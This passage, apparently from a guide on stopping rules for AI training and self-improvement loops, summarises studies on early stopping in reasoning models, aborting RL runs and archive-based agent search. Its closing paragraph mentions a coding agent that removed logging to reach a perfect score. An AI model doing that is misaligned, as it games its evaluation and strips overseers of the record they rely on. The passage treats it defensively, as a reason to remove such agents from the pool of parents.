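Before building a stopping rule, an operator can ask how much a perfect one would help. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) measured this for reasoning models, which sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they keep thinking.

They distinguish the chance that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now from the chance that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the first chance is higher. Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in one and a 25% chance in the other. The model should stop the first chain and continue the second. The forecast for the final answer is the same in both, so it isn't enough to decide which chain to stop.

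Zhou and colleagues tested two models on competition math, with checks every 512 tokens. A perfect rule, which knew the right answers and stopped each chain at its best point, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. It also used 39% fewer tokens. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One that stopped when successive answers agreed used 42% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy to 65.5%.

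The possible gain was small because the models seldom lost a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the smaller model had a correct answer and let it continue four times from each. From 348 of those points, all four continuations ended with a correct answer.

Accuracy among the chains still running fell at longer lengths because correct chains were more likely to have finished, so the fall is not evidence that longer reasoning does harm. If three of four chains are correct and two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed. For the smaller model, accuracy among the chains that kept going rose by 8.5 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the loss of finished chains lowered the average by 16.8 points.

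The two-point limit doesn't apply to loops that optimize a proxy, because these models were not optimizing a score as they reasoned and rarely lost their correct answers. In the science run without rubric dropout, the gold score ended 21.5 points below its peak, so stopping at the right time would have gained far more than two points. The warning about averages still applies. If an operator runs many loops and some finish early, the average score of the others can fall even if every loop is still improving, so the operator should follow the same group of runs from one check to the next.

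### When aborting runs saves computing

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, counted the training steps lost to false stops. They used reinforcement learning to train controllers for simulated walking robots. In some runs, the network that estimates future reward produced larger and larger values until training failed. Their rule aborted a run at step 15,000 if these values had grown too fast early in training. They counted a correct abort as saving the steps the run would otherwise have taken before failing, and a false abort as losing the full 80,000-step budget.

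On 64 runs with a two-legged robot, the rule correctly aborted 22 runs, wrongly aborted six and missed nine that later failed. The correct aborts saved about 924,000 steps, but the false aborts lost 480,000, leaving a net saving of 444,000 steps, or 9.9% of the computing.

These figures fit the threshold above. A false abort lost 80,000 steps and a correct one saved about 42,000 on average, so aborting saved steps overall only if more than 80/(80 + 42), or 66%, of the aborts were correct, and 79% were.

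The median stopping rule, common in searches for good training settings, ends runs whose reward is low compared with others. On the same 64 runs, it produced a net loss of 588,000 steps, and on 32 runs with a four-legged robot it lost another 706,000. Weak early performance poorly predicted which runs would fail later.

The growth rule is of little use for most refinement loops. A loop that edits text or programs has no such value network, and runaway value estimates are a different problem from metric exploitation. Bu and colleagues also had to set the threshold using runs whose outcomes they knew, and with another training algorithm the rule wasted more computing than it saved. Their accounting is easier to reuse. An operator can replay a proposed rule on finished runs, subtract the computing lost to false stops, and check whether the rule would have saved any overall.

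### Temporary dips and stepping stones

A fall in quality can be temporary. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose score on school math problems rose sharply early in one training stage, fell later in that stage and recovered in the next. The researchers suggest that the model had temporarily specialized in that stage's data rather than lost its mathematical ability. A rule that counted declines on this test alone might have ended the stage early, even though many other scores were steady or rising.

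Zhou and colleagues deliberately caused a dip in accuracy. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and giving a different one. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it kept reasoning, almost as often as without the false hint. Stopping at the first sign of damage would have caused most of the loss in this experiment.

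Some search methods, such as Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, deliberately keep low-scoring versions. The system chooses which coding agent to modify next based on each agent's score and how few successors it has, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one coding benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

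The full system did better than a version without the archive, which always modified its most recent agent. This supports keeping older agents to return to. It doesn't show how many of the low scorers were useful, because always modifying the best agent would probably also have done better than always modifying the latest one.

In a search like this, it makes more sense to apply the stopping rule to the best hidden score in the whole archive than to stop because one line of descent has declined twice. The rule should also allow enough rounds for a weak version to produce successors. H is fairly low because the archive preserves earlier versions, and F may be high if a branch that looks unpromising could still lead to a large gain. Both are reasons to wait for stronger evidence before ending the run.

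An archive needs separate protection against exploits because they tend to have high scores. The agent that removed the logging and reached a perfect score would be a likely choice for further modification, and its successors could inherit the trick. The operator should remove such an agent from the pool of possible parents as soon as someone confirms the exploit, then let the rest of the search continue.
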